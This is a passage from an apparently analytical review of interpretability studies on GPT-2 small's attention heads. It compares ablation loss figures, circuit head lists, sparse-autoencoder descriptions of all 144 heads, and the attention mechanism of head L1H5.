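| L11H10 | Negative | Names: 3.27 to 4.07, without L10H7 | |

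L10H7's cell is empty because its published loss figures cover the direct and indirect paths separately. Balogh's figures for L0H1 and L3H0 come from constructed sentences. The only figure for the induction heads is for removing five together.

Only two of the table's 18 rows, L4H11 and L0H10, have both kinds of measurement, and they can't establish a relationship between task effect and loss. The two heads have similar effects on the naming task (0.97 and 1.06) but very different losses.

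### Does detecting duplicates explain L0H10?

Removing L0H10 raises loss more than removing any other single head in the published figures. Wang and colleagues' knockout list includes it as a duplicate-token head, but the evidence for that label is weak. They found the head through its influence on the S-inhibition heads' keys, and called it fuzzy because it also attends to tokens between the two occurrences of the name. On random tokens, L0H1 and L3H0 are among the three heads that attend most to an earlier copy of the current token, but L0H10 doesn't stand out. On OpenWebText, it mostly attends to the current token itself. It does attend to an earlier copy when the current token is a repeated name.

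This function is unlikely to explain a 1.25-nat increase in average loss. If repeated names made up 5% of the story's tokens, the loss on each would have to rise by 25 nats to produce that average, but even guessing uniformly over the vocabulary gives a loss of only 10.8 nats. The argument isn't conclusive, because later heads can carry information from a repeated name to other positions, where the loss could also rise.

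The results on Ryu's plausibility sentences suggest the same thing. Removing L0H10 also made the verbs in these sentences harder to predict. In the example sentence, the verb "shattered" follows "accidentally", which is neither a name nor a repeated word.

The head's attention to the current token may explain this better. A head that attends to the current token adds a vector that depends mainly on that token, much like a second token embedding. Removing that vector could disturb predictions at every position.

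The sequence experiments loosely fit this explanation. L0H10 is in none of the three circuits that Lan and Barez found, so replacing its output with its output from another prompt did little damage. The two prompts differed only in the sequence members, so the current token was the same at most positions, and the swap would have left a token-dependent vector unchanged there.

Nobody appears to have tested this idea directly. A test could replace L0H10's output at each position with its average over other occurrences of the same token. If that removed most of the 1.25-nat increase in loss, the head would mainly contribute a fixed vector for each token, and its response to duplicates would account for little of the increase.

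### Describing all 144 heads

In 2024, researchers tried to describe every head in GPT-2 small without starting from a particular task. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a model's internal vector from a few "features" in a large dictionary. Many of these features are easier to interpret than the numbers in the original vector. For example, one might be active only when a passage repeats an earlier phrase.

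They trained one autoencoder per layer on the outputs of the layer's twelve heads, joining the 64 numbers from each head into a vector of 768. Each feature therefore also has twelve blocks of 64 numbers, one for each head, and the size of a block indicates how strongly that head writes the feature. For each head, an annotator looked at the ten features with the largest blocks for that head and noted any common theme.

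All 144 heads have a brief description, so in the loosest sense each has a described function. The researchers regard these descriptions as rough summaries of a head's most noticeable effects.

| Themes among a head's ten features | Heads |
|---|---|
| One theme | 14 |
| One theme, with one or two exceptions | 8 |
| Two themes | 4 |
| More varied | 118 |

From this they estimate that over 90% of heads do at least two different jobs. Unrelated features are good evidence that a head has more than one function, provided the features are accurate. It is less certain that the 14 apparent specialists each have only one function, because an eleventh feature could belong to a different theme.

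L10H2 is a backup name-mover in the circuit, but its main features suggested that it instead copies numbers and completes web addresses. The researchers zeroed each head in layer 10 on synthetic prompts for these two tasks. Zeroing L10H2 raised the loss clearly more than zeroing the others on both tasks.

This is the only set of descriptions they report testing by head ablation. The test measured loss on prompts written to elicit the suspected functions, so the result can't be converted into a ΔL for ordinary text without knowing how often such tokens occur there. For some other heads, they searched OpenWebText for the predicted behaviour and got messier results, often because the first description was too broad.

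They also tested two induction heads by changing the text instead of the model. L5H1 seemed to respond to longer repeated phrases than L5H5. When they altered passages so that only one token before the expected continuation matched, L5H1's average attention to the right position fell from about 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's stayed near 0.45. The two heads clearly function differently, although both are classed as induction heads, but this test doesn't show removing which head would increase loss more.

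### L1H5: a mechanism without a loss figure

The attention pattern of L1H5 is one of the best understood in the model. Researchers found in 2025 that L1H5 attends from a word to other words in the same category, such as from "red" to "green" and "blue", but not to the same word. If there is no related word, it attends to the start of the text.

Almost all of this pattern follows from the head's query and key weights. If x is the vector for a token, the head's attention score from that token to another copy of itself depends on

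Σ λᵢ (pᵢ · x)²

where the pᵢ are fixed directions and the λᵢ are their eigenvalues, the numbers that determine how much each direction adds or subtracts. If every λᵢ were positive, a token would tend to score highly with itself. Of the 64 eigenvalues that the researchers computed, 33 were negative. When they weakened or reversed these, tokens attended to themselves more, and the grouping by category remained.

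This explains where L1H5 attends, but not what it copies from those positions or how much later layers use it. The researchers ran mean ablations on the components before L1H5, not on the head itself, to find out what its attention depends on. The token embedding and the first MLP mattered, while position embeddings and the attention heads of layer 0 had almost no effect.

In the sequence study, removing L1H5 lowered the score by 13% to 38%, so the head has some influence on the output. It is unknown how often matching words by category helps with ordinary text, or by how many nats. A head's attention can therefore be described in detail without any estimate of its ΔL.

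### Do the named heads matter most?

The published losses don't show whether heads with known functions matter most, because no head without a known function has a published figure of its own. Only four heads have a published loss increase for complete removal (L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 and L4H11), and all four are on Wang and colleagues' list.

The head whose ablation is known to raise loss the most has a known function, but this only weakly supports the claim. If having a known function were unrelated to the effect on loss, there would still be an 18% chance that this head was one of the 26 with known functions. Ryu's histogram doesn't label the other heads with large effects, so all or none of them could have known functions.

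In the other evidence, named heads matter little more for loss than other heads. Ablating L4H11 increases loss by a small amount, and ablating the five induction heads increases it only slightly more per head than ablating the rest of their group. In GPT-2 large, Wang removed the five heads with the strongest induction attention pattern and lost only 3.6% of the induction gain, so a head can have this pattern and still be dispensable for induction.

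A proper test would measure ΔL for all 144 heads on the same broad text and compare each named head with unnamed heads in the same layer. Matching by layer is important because 13 of the 26 circuit heads are in the last three layers, so a difference between named and unnamed heads could otherwise be due to layer alone.

As a rough benchmark, chance would put about two of the 26 heads among the ten whose ablation raises the model's loss most, and five or more less than 2% of the time. Fixing the list of named heads before seeing the losses would also matter, because researchers are likely to investigate and name any head whose ablation raises loss a lot.

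### Do names follow what researchers looked for?

The evidence for this claim is better. Three of the studies list heads they associate with a behaviour: 26 for the naming task, 23 in at least one sequence circuit, and 19 that Ryu links to plausibility. Together the lists cover 52 heads, but only L0H1 and L10H7 are on all three.

| Lists compared | Heads in common | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
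| Naming and sequences | 5 | 4.2 |
| Naming and plausibility | 6 | 3.4 |
| Sequences and plausibility | 7 | 3.0 |

The naming and sequence circuits share barely more heads than two random lists of the same length would. Lan and Barez also kept the 26 naming heads and all the MLPs, and ablated everything else. On the sequence tasks this model scored between −7% and −16% of the intact model's performance, so on average it rated the wrong answer above the right one. A different task would have produced a different set of named heads.

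The inspection of all 144 heads was not limited to one task, and it often gave different descriptions of the heads from the naming task. It associated L7H9, an S-inhibition head, with phrases that give reasons. Among the backup heads, it associated L10H6 with official titles and L10H10 with completing words from a capital letter. For some heads, it found no sign of their role in the naming task, possibly because that role is a minor part of what they do.

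Whether a head gets a name can also depend on the threshold researchers choose. By the loosest definition, a previous-token head attends more, on average, to the token just before the current one than to any other relative position, and 69 of the 144 heads qualify. L4H11 gives the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as everything else combined, while L3H3 gives it about twice as much. Wang and colleagues list L4H11 and L2H2 as previous-token heads because they affected the induction heads in their task.

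But for some heads, the function that researchers found on a narrow task seems to be a large part of what the head does in general. The annotator in the 2024 inspection mostly didn't know which heads earlier work had studied, and still identified L3H0 as a duplicate-token head, L4H11 as a previous-token head and L6H9 as an induction head. The annotator also described L9H9, a name-mover head, as copying mainly names.
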